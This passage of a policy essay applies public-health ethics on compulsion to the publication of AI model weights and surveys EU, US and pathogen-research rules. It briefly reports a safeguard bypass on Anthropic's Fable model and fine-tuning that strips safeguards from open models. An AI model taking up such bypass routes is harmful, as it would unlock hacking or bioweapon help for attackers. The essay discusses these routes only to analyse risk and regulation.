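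The two lists differ on how officials should establish that a measure is necessary. Upshur allows more coercive methods only after less coercive ones have failed. Childress and colleagues let officials skip the milder measure if they have good reason to believe it wouldn't work. Upshur's rule better protects people from officials who use force too soon, but it suits a slow disease like tuberculosis better than a fast outbreak, in which many people could die during a month of failed persuasion.

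New medical knowledge can also change the result. Childress and colleagues judge that early proposals for mandatory HIV screening of pregnant women failed every one of their tests. After doctors learned that the drug zidovudine could prevent transmission from mother to child, a positive test could help protect the baby. This strengthened the case for some kind of screening programme, but did not settle whether the test should be compulsory.

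The duty to support people under quarantine rests partly on fairness, but support also makes them more likely to comply. *COVID-19 and the ethics of quarantine* applies Upshur's principles to Eyam, an English village that quarantined itself during a plague outbreak in the 1660s. People outside left food at the village boundary. Without that food, the villagers would have had to choose between breaking the quarantine and going hungry.

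### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics ranks policies on a ladder from least to most intrusive, and more intrusive policies need stronger justification.

| Rung, from the bottom | Example |
|---|---|
| Do nothing or monitor | Track cases of a disease |
| Provide information | Encourage people to walk more |
| Enable choice | Give free fruit to schoolchildren |
| Change the default | Serve a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips |
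| Offer incentives | Give tax breaks for bicycles |
| Use disincentives | Tax cigarettes |
| Restrict choice | Remove unhealthy ingredients from food |
| Eliminate choice | Isolate patients with infectious diseases |

In *Snakes and Ladders*, Dawson (2016) objects that this order depends on liberty alone. The Council says it also cares about health, fairness and the needs of vulnerable people, but a policy's place on the ladder doesn't reflect any of these. Dawson also doubts that the rungs are in the right order even if liberty is all that matters. A new cycle lane, for example, counts as enabling choice and so ranks as more intrusive than a leaflet, although it takes no freedom away and gives cyclists a new option. He sees no clear reason why taxing tobacco should be more objectionable than paying people to quit.

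*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticises the assumption that people have the most autonomy when the state does nothing. It proposes a ladder with one side for policies that increase people's autonomy and another for policies that reduce it. A programme that helps smokers overcome an addiction could then count as increasing their autonomy.

The Council does say in its report that doing nothing also needs a justification and that officials should weigh lost liberty against the benefits. The ladder is a useful reminder to look for milder options before compulsion, but it is a poor guide to the final decision because a measure on a low rung may protect hardly anyone. Dawson argues that a British government used it as a guide to the final decision, to justify a preference for information campaigns and voluntary deals with industry.

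### Arguments for vaccine mandates

A vaccine mandate is in one respect harder to justify than a smoking ban, because it requires people to accept an injection. Even so, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) that a state may fine adults who refuse vaccination, as long as the mandate is reasonable.

One justification for compulsion is a duty not to impose risks on others. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air in celebration. The shooter doesn't mean to hit anyone and usually doesn't, but has no right to expose strangers to the danger. Jason Brennan, a libertarian philosopher, argues that people may not take part in a group activity that imposes an unjust risk on others, even if each person's share of the risk is tiny.

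Cannon, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, even regards infecting people without their consent as violence. But he also counts the violence of enforcement, and accepts public-health measures only if they minimise total violence. He quotes foreign doctors who broke down doors to vaccinate families by force during the 1970s campaign against smallpox in India and Bangladesh. In his view, a mandate that saves lives could still be wrong if enforcing it required enough violence.

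Alberto Giubilini and others start instead from a duty of easy rescue, under which people should prevent serious harm to others when doing so would be only a small burden. The standard example, from the philosopher Peter Singer, is a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Giubilini extends the duty to groups, whose members can together prevent an epidemic if each accepts a small burden, such as vaccination. The duty doesn't apply to someone with a serious allergy to the vaccine, because their burden wouldn't be small.

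Giubilini also describes herd immunity as a public good. When enough people are immune, an infection spreads less easily, which protects even those who refused the vaccine. People can therefore benefit without contributing, but if too many do so, the protection disappears. Governments often use compulsion to solve such problems, as when they collect taxes for defence. However, Johnson and colleagues note that ethicists generally consider it more important to avoid harming people than to benefit them, so the public-good argument is probably weaker than an argument from harm. A government might also get enough people vaccinated by paying them rather than compelling them.

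### Doubts about transmission and small contributions

Most of these arguments fail if a vaccine protects only the person who takes it, as the tetanus vaccine does because tetanus doesn't pass from person to person. Refusing such a vaccine exposes nobody else to infection, and vaccination can't produce herd immunity. The duty of easy rescue might still apply, but only weakly, since the main benefit to others would be less pressure on hospitals. A mandate would be mostly paternalistic, like a seat-belt law. COVID-19 vaccines were an intermediate case, because their protection against infection faded within months and was weaker against later variants, while their protection against severe illness lasted longer.

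The number of deaths a hospital vaccine mandate prevents depends on how much the vaccine reduces transmission. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unvaccinated workers, and 10% of them will catch a virus this winter. Those 100 workers infect 50 patients, one of whom (2%) dies. A mandate would prevent 0.8 deaths on average if the vaccine cuts infections among the workers by 80%, but only 0.1 if it cuts them by 10%.

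If the same 1,000 people instead work in offices, where they infect 50 healthy young colleagues who each face a 0.01% risk of death, even the better vaccine prevents only 0.004 deaths. Johnson and colleagues therefore favour selective mandates for people whose work or daily life brings them into contact with the vulnerable.

In this example, the objection that one person's refusal makes almost no difference is much more persuasive for the office worker than for the hospital worker. Each hospital worker who refuses the better vaccine adds a risk of about 1 in 1,250 that a patient will die. Refusing will probably kill nobody, but the same is true of firing a gun into the air, and 1 in 1,250 is a lot of risk to impose on a patient to avoid an injection. For the office worker, the risk is 1 in 250,000.

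The objection to compulsory vaccination is also stronger when herd immunity exists, since one more refusal adds very little risk. The remaining complaint is that the person who refuses benefits from other people's vaccinations. That may be unfair, but it is more doubtful that the state should punish it.

Easy rescue has a further problem, because complying with a mandate may be easy while the penalty for refusing is severe. In 2021 the South African gaming company Goldrush required its staff to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and dismissed an employee who refused. A state arbitration body upheld the dismissal, partly because her job brought her into daily contact with colleagues. Johnson and colleagues question whether losing a job is too harsh a penalty where work is scarce and many people have no savings. Before dismissing such an employee, a company could often ask her to work from home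 or wear a mask.

### What mandates achieve and what they cost

Mandates can change behaviour a great deal. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that seat-belt use became nearly universal only after the law required it. In 2016 California ended exemptions from school vaccine requirements for personal beliefs, and the share of kindergarten children with all required vaccines rose from about 93% to about 96% within a year. But schools had also become stricter about children with incomplete records, so the new law probably wasn't the only cause. Medical exemptions more than doubled from a very low level, which suggests that some parents used these exemptions as another way to refuse.

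Mandates can also provoke resistance. *When Are Vaccine Mandates Appropriate?* (Shachar and Reiss, 2020) describes riots against England's vaccination act of 1853, which imposed heavy fines, and says that a milder law eventually replaced it. Parliament first made the rules stricter, and did not let parents refuse on grounds of conscience until 1898. The case is evidence that harsh enforcement can create lasting opposition, but not that mandates collapse quickly.

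The effect of a penalty depends on why people refuse. Shachar and Reiss suggest that a harsh one might persuade a religious objector but make a political libertarian more determined to refuse. A fine also does nothing to restore trust among people who have good reason to distrust the authorities, such as African-American parents who remember the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

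Distrust was an even bigger problem during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that began in 2018. Preliminary results put the effectiveness of an experimental vaccine at 97.5%, but attackers struck treatment centres in two cities, and some places were too dangerous for vaccinators to visit. Shachar and Reiss think a vaccine mandate could be ethical there in principle, but that officials should first consider how dangerous the disease is, whether milder measures have failed, how much people trust the government, and whether everyone can get the vaccine. If the state can't enforce the mandate or supply the vaccine, the mandate would cause resentment without protecting anyone.

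These cases show that backlash happens, but not how often. Countries also tend to introduce mandates when uptake is already falling or an outbreak has frightened people, so simply comparing uptake before and after a mandate can overstate or understate its effect.

### How far the answer depends on the place

Johnson and colleagues conclude that no justification for coercion works everywhere. They compare the European Union with the United Kingdom, which both want to slow the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The EU banned farmers from giving antibiotics to groups of healthy animals. British farmers had already cut their use of antibiotics in livestock by 55% since 2014, largely through voluntary action. The same ban might therefore be justified in the EU but unnecessarily restrictive in the UK.

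In an example from Malawi, health programmes give people HIV tests to take home to their partners, which can help couples get treatment sooner. But a woman who brings a test home may seem to be accusing her husband of infidelity, which can put her in danger where domestic violence is common. So even a policy that looks voluntary and carries no penalty could do more harm than good.

So far the argument is compatible with the usual tests, since officials already have to look at local facts when they ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate. But Johnson and colleagues also question whether the presumption in favour of liberty belongs in every country. Some African traditions, such as Ubuntu, define a person through relationships with the community, and individual consent may carry less weight in a society that accepts such a view. This claim is more controversial, because a government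 could use it to excuse coercion that many of its citizens reject, and people within one country often disagree about how much liberty matters. Johnson and colleagues note that Ubuntu's concern for peaceful relations can also count against compulsion, and they don't argue that communal traditions always favour it.

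## Does the public-health case for compulsion apply to model release?

The public-health case for compulsion supports a legal duty to test a capable model before publishing its weights. It would also support withholding the weights of a model that could help a novice kill large numbers of people. It gives much less support to blocking a release that adds little to what anyone can already download. But the comparison with infection is loose, and the rules on dangerous pathogen research fit model release better than quarantine does.

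### The argument from lost control

1. Compulsion is easier to justify when neither the people who cause a serious harm nor the people exposed to it can control it.
2. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how people use the model.
3. Some misuse would seriously harm people who can't protect themselves.
4. Duties before release would prevent enough of this harm to be worth their cost.
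5. The law should therefore impose stronger duties before release on developers that publish weights than on those that serve their models.

Step 1 is a moral premise from public-health ethics. Step 2 is empirical and has the best support. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights in 2024, found that misuse of downloaded weights may be hard to monitor or control unless the user uploads the altered model publicly. Step 3 is also empirical, but it covers both documented harms, such as sexual images of real people, and forecasts, such as an engineered pandemic. Without step 4, the argument would justify duties that achieve nothing. This step is partly moral, because it requires weighing lives against liberty and lost benefits. Combining these steps into a case about model weights is an inference, since the ethicists were writing about quarantine and vaccination, not AI.

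The argument has an obvious weakness, because a typhoid carrier can't stop carrying the bacteria, while a developer has complete control over its weights until it publishes them. Publishing is more like Mary Mallon's decision to go back to cooking than like her infection. The state would be regulating the last decision at which the developer can still prevent the harm. This probably makes compulsion easier to justify, because the developer can comply by not uploading a file and can still serve the model.

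### When someone else does the harm

Unlike the spread of a virus, misuse of a model requires someone to choose to do wrong. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to blame the manufacturer. Farahany (2025), in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, describes holding up a paperclip and asking her law class whether it was a weapon. If any possible misuse justified regulation, the state would have to regulate nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a narrower criterion, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

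Some scientists have claimed that they may ignore how others will use their discoveries. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, tests this claim by comparing scientists with other suppliers. Most people expect arms manufacturers to consider who might misuse their weapons, and expect the same of companies whose cleaning chemicals can be used to make illegal drugs. These companies don't intend the misuse, which may weaken their obligation to consider it but doesn't remove it. Douglas sees no good reason to treat scientific knowledge differently.

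Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?* calls it negligent not to think about plausible unintended effects, and reckless to recognise them and do nothing. By that standard, a developer that publishes a highly capable model without testing it is negligent, and one that finds a dangerous ability and publishes the model without addressing it is reckless.

The developer's responsibility has limits too. *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* argues that researchers who carefully predict and reduce misuse should feel only "agent regret" if someone misuses their work. Philosophers use this term for what a driver feels after hitting a child through no fault of their own. Similarly, Abungu (2026) explains that negligence law makes people liable only for injuries that were a foreseeable result of their carelessness. *Criminal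 Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that under German criminal law, when a third party alters a model and a user then makes child abuse images with it, liability shifts mainly to whoever altered it last. But giving a model away doesn't excuse carelessness. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi compares that excuse to an old, discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits.

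Most of the blame for an attack belongs to the attacker, but the developer has a duty to look for foreseeable dangers and reduce them. Compulsion doesn't require blame, since officials may restrict a disease carrier who has done nothing wrong. The presence of a wrongdoer matters more because the law can deter a person but not a virus. By inference from the least restrictive means test, if the threat of prison deters most fraudsters, the state has less need to restrict the models they might use. Punishment works less well against attackers who are abroad or expect to die, and nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic. The case for regulating developers therefore gets stronger as the harm becomes larger and harder to repair.

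The state could also let developers decide whether to publish a model and let victims sue them after an attack. But the legal scholar Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A legal duty to test would at least stop developers from benefiting when they don't investigate.

A developer might reply that someone else would publish a similar model anyway. Douglas considers this defence in the case of bird flu research. In January 2012, scientists who had made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets agreed to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas adds that even if one person's contribution makes no difference, they may have reason not to join a group that does harm. This is a moral reason for restraint when many releases each add a small risk.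 However, a voluntary pause would probably be harder to maintain among AI developers because they compete for customers in several countries.

### Companies, strangers and forecasts

Quarantine confines a person, and vaccination involves an injection into a person's body. A rule on model release usually restricts a company, whose lost profits are a weaker objection than a person's loss of freedom or bodily integrity. This makes compulsion easier to justify for model release, but less so when the developer is a university laboratory or an individual. Losses to users also weaken the case for compulsion.

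A bigger difference is that published weights can help strangers, including hospitals, researchers and people who defend computer systems, while a carrier's freedom mostly benefits the carrier. Withholding a model could also expose people to harm if defenders needed it to find flaws before attackers did, so the greater weight that ethicists usually give to avoiding harm doesn't settle the matter.

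Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem by asking how soon each group would find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. The chance that a group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), where 1/λ is its average waiting time. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. These are assumptions, not measurements:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Chance that only publication would have given them one by then |
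|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual criminals with no other source | About 0% | About 100% |

In this example, withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but casual criminals gain the most from publication. Commey stresses that the decision to publish also depends on how much harm each group does and on irreversible losses. The case for publishing is therefore probably stronger for hacking than for biology. Defenders can use a model to repair software, whereas the people newly enabled by a biology model would be novices, and the public can't protect itself from a virus by downloading a model.

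Finally, quarantine usually deals with diseases that have already killed people, while the worst harms from open weights are still forecasts. Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source web software Drupal, wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had made mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier, though he thought one eventually would. He would allow publication by default and block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophe much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

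Özcan and colleagues instead put the burden of proof on the developer, and would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* reports that the German Ethics Council took a similar position on hazardous biological research, relying on the precautionary principle, which requires scientists to show that such research should go ahead. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* objects that this principle gives scientists little guidance. For model release, one could invoke precaution both against publishing a model that helps attackers and against withholding one that defenders need.

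### The precedent of pathogen research

Biologists sometimes make a virus more dangerous in order to learn how to prevent a pandemic. Model release is similar in that people create the hazard for a good purpose, nobody can take back what has been published, and much of the feared harm would come from people other than the creators. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore proposed adapting the rules for such "dual-use research of concern" to language models. They answered the objection that pathogens exist in nature while AI systems are human creations by pointing out that the H5N1 viruses altered in such research had not existed in nature either.

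Many biologists accept that they have duties concerning misuse by others. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces a 2005 statement, endorsed by science academies in more than 60 countries, which said that a scientist's good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* summarises a list of duties that includes not publishing sensitive information and limiting access to dangerous materials.

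The United States made its rules stricter in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that could have serious consequences for society. If an experiment only might produce such an outcome, the researcher and their institution must first assess its risks and benefits, and an independent body then reviews it. Institutions and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

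Banning the worst cases and reviewing uncertain ones would also suit model release, but the policy mostly doesn't extend to AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, and that a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

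The policy also relies on federal funding, which the largest AI developers don't need. Grinbaum and Adomaitis saw this as a major obstacle to applying such rules to AI. Governments would need a law that covers private companies. The benefits of a model are also harder to assess than those of an experiment, because a general-purpose model has no single aim. But a model may help novices more than a scientific paper would, since it can answer questions and explain what went wrong.

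The rules on pathogens also show how a broad restriction can affect the wrong people. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says in the article that the new policy could be too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that an American microbiologists' society objected that parts of the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

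Vague wording was a problem under earlier rules. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe guidelines that asked biologists to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard they could hardly apply. The 2026 policy is somewhat clearer because it excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. A law on model release should probably go further and name the abilities it covers and the tests for them.

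### Three models, two ways to release them

Suppose three developers each plan to publish a model and also serve it through a monitored interface. The small model summarises text on a phone and is far below the frontier. The matching model can hack about as well as open-weight models that anyone can already download. The dangerous model could guide a novice through making a virus that might kill millions of people, and no open-weight model can yet do this. The models are invented, and the verdicts in the table are inferences from the public-health tests:

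| Model | Justified duties if served | Justified duties if published |
|---|---|---|
| Small | No special duties | No special duties |
| Matching | Test it, watch for misuse and act on it | Test it, including with adversarial fine-tuning |
| Dangerous | Test it, vet users, maintain strong safeguards and protect the weights from theft | Test it, and withhold the weights until the danger is gone |

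Restricting the small model would fail the effectiveness test because it would prevent hardly any harm. That conclusion would change if the model made realistic pictures of people. A provider could then block requests for sexual images of real people, while a developer that published the weights would have to reduce the model's ability to make them before release.

Banning the release of a model that only matches those already available would also do little, since attackers could use another model. But the developer needs to test the model to know that it only matches the others, and someone else should check the result. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* criticises OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with a baseline that keeps changing and for doing so without external oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without comparable evaluations.

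Requiring developers to watch for misuse of models whose weights they publish would effectively ban publication. Buytaert proposes giving each party duties over what it controls. Developers would answer for testing, download sites for showing where a model came from, companies that build products for what those products can do, and users for deliberate misuse. By the same reasoning, a company that hosts an equivalent model for customers should monitor its use.

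The choice between releasing a model's weights and serving it through a monitored interface matters most when the model is dangerous. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, suggests that no user should get help evading the checks on DNA orders. Accredited researchers could still get help designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots. Only a provider that keeps the weights can give users different levels of access. Serving a dangerous model is justified only if these safeguards work, so if ordinary users could easily get around them, the provider should not serve the model either.

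The best-known estimate of the deaths that publishing such a model might cause comes from Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*. He estimated about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if such models were served behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1% a year would account for 30,000 expected deaths, so the full estimate assumes a higher chance or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain.

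Suppose the estimate is a thousand times too high, and the true figure is 100 deaths a year. Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, so the annual loss would be between $100 million and $1 billion. A test that cost $5 million would pay for itself if it prevented even 5% of that loss. Withholding the model might not be worthwhile, because people could lose benefits worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This suggests settling the dispute over the burden of proof by accepting weak evidence of danger for a cheap test but requiring much stronger evidence for a ban.

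Greenblatt doesn't advocate a ban. He thinks open weights help outside researchers make later AI systems safer, and that this probably prevents more deaths than publication causes. He doesn't advocate publication either, because it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models. Another problem under the public-health tests is that the people who might die haven't agreed to the risk. Better access for safety researchers would also be a milder way to get much of the benefit, since Greenblatt accepts that open weights would matter much less if companies provided it.

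Better screening of DNA orders, with strict checks on customers, might make it unnecessary to withhold the dangerous model's weights. Greenblatt thinks this could remove most of the risk from models at this level. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. In public health, officials can often try a milder measure first and become stricter if it fails. They couldn't withhold weights that were already public, so the screening would have to work before the developer released them.

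### What the government would owe in return

If the state compels developers, it should tell them in advance what would lead it to block a release. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise limits on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them. The state should also explain each decision publicly, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

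The American pathogen policy is a useful model for some of these duties. It requires the independent review body to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body should normally finish a review within 90 days, and it must report publicly on its recommendations each year. The government must review the policy at least every four years. A four-year interval would be far too long for model weights, because an equivalent model may become public within months. A restriction on a particular model should probably expire after six months unless the government shows that the restriction still prevents harm.

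The government would also need enough expertise to judge the tests. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* argues that scientists are prone to bias when they assess their own work, and that others should share the responsibility. Douglas suggests a specialist agency, which could assess whole categories of research and save scientists time. But he warns that this division of labour works only if the regulators do their part. A developer can't excuse itself by saying that safety is the government's job when no competent agency exists.

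Researchers who lose access to weights deserve help, just as people in quarantine deserve food. The government could pay for secure computing centres where approved researchers could examine restricted models, and subsidise tests for small laboratories. The American pathogen policy includes no funding for scientists whose projects it stops. A large company that knew the rules before it trained a model has a weaker claim to compensation, particularly if it can still earn money by serving the model. Its claim would be stronger if the government changed the rules after the company had paid for training.

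Approval for researchers would also have to be quick. Farahany recounts an example from the legal scholar Daniel Ho, whose university, Stanford, began requiring legal review of all election research after one project allegedly broke election law. Election research there almost stopped, just when people needed it.

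## How do current laws and policies treat the two kinds of release?

The main rules in force in the European Union, the United States and China don't impose the stricter duties that the public-health argument supports before a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. The EU and California impose the same main duties on developers of the most powerful models whether they serve the models or publish the weights. The EU also exempts developers of less powerful open-source models from some paperwork, the US government's voluntary review reportedly excludes open models, and China's binding rules mostly apply to AI services. The two frontier models that the US government forced offline in June 2026 were both served models.

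### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers anyone who places a "general-purpose AI model" on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. Under guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these rules, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can produce language, images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

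Open release reduces these duties. The provider of an open-source model doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and a provider outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers must still have the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can examine a published model, but the weights don't show how the developer trained and tested it, as the documentation would.

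An open-weight model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets people use, change and pass on the model freely, and its provider publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. The guidelines exclude licences that limit use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail because it makes large hosts sign a separate agreement. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act also disqualifies open-source models that their makers charge for. Under the much stricter definition in Singapore's framework, a developer should provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from scratch, a standard few open-weight models would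 meet.

A model loses the exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate other models, for example because of their abilities or number of users. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so a model that uses 50 billion weights per token, as Kimi K3 does, would exceed the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Because the presumption depends on the amount of computation, it can apply to one model and not to another that is equally good at hacking.

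The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties are worded the same for served and published models but affect them differently. A developer that has published the weights has no logs to search for incidents and little left to protect from theft. If it can't reduce a serious risk in a way that lasts after publication, it can arguably comply only by keeping the weights private, although the Act doesn't say so outright.

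People who fine-tune a published model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computing. Removing safeguards takes far less. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, they used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in the original training. An attacker would need about 600 times as much to become a provider. The duties stay with the original developer, who can no longer control the model. Criminal law still applies to the person who misuses it.

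The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

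The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but such an order would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

### What an exemption does to developers' incentives

An exemption for open models could persuade some developers to publish weights they would otherwise keep private. Qiu and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of two companies. One trains a general-purpose AI model and decides how open to make it. The other fine-tunes it for a particular field, and the two share the revenue.

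Openness, ω, runs from nearly 0 for a closed model to 1 for a model with every component public and no limits on use. The regulator sets a threshold, θ, above which a model counts as open source. A developer below the threshold pays p, the cost of the duties that open models escape. The developer's profit is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where p drops out if ω is at least θ. Here α₀ is the performance of the original model and α₁ its performance after the specialist has improved it, which also equals the revenue. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue from a closed model and a reputational benefit ε from an open one. The cost of running the model is c, and opening the model shifts that cost to its users. The α₀ω term is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely.

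Comparing a closed model with one that just meets the threshold gives the penalty at which the developer is indifferent between them:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5, and the specialist barely improves the model, so α₀ and α₁ are both 1. The developer will open the model only if the duties cost more than 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) = 0.67, or 67% of the revenue. For a model that performs five times as well, the duties must cost more than 3.35. A fixed penalty that leads the developer to open a weak model may therefore have no effect on a strong one.

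The paperwork that the EU waives almost certainly costs a leading developer much less than 0.67 of its revenue. But 0.5 of that 0.67 comes from the assumption that opening a model is very expensive. Without that cost, the figure would be 0.17, and the exemption might matter to a developer with modest revenue.

Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome. If the openness threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty or, in extreme cases, doesn't release the model at all. If the model is weak, a suitable rule can benefit both companies, because greater openness lets the specialist improve the model enough to raise their joint revenue. If the model is strong, a suitable rule benefits the specialist at the developer's expense. Meta, for example, gave up licensing revenue when it released its Llama models, which others used to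 build improved versions such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

They conclude that regulators should adjust penalties according to a model's performance. But their calculations leave out misuse, and they acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider the safety risks of more capable models. They also assume a single developer, but real developers may publish weights because a competitor has.

The EU avoids part of this problem by offering no exemption for systemic-risk models, so developers gain no legal advantage from publishing them. Developers still gain one from publishing less powerful models, including image generators that people can fine-tune to make sexual images of real people.

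### The June 2026 export directive

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model". Tech Policy Press notes that the order forbids any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which rules out approving AI models the way the FDA approves medicines, a comparison some officials had made earlier.

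On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had released on June 9. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. It couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide.

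The order was an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can use such a letter to require a licence immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

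The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. It came after Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic says amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing new ones. More than 80 cybersecurity executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated.

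The government may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about the hacking abilities a better bypass could unlock. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which is far better at hacking than the models that reproduced Amazon's results. That concern would be reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't show that anyone had gained access to those abilities through Fable.

### Is using a model an export?

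The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

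It is less clear whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to apply this rule to Fable, because users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS decided in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology was not a release. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought the agency lacked that power.

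The government could reply that access to a served model lets foreign companies distill it. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releases to foreigners within the United States doesn't cover that version. If the possibility of such laborious copying doesn't make providing that version a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make serving a model one. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, though it doesn't show that distillation is harmless.

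Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make something export law already regulates. This theory doesn't fit the letter well, because the letter named the two models and not any particular answers.

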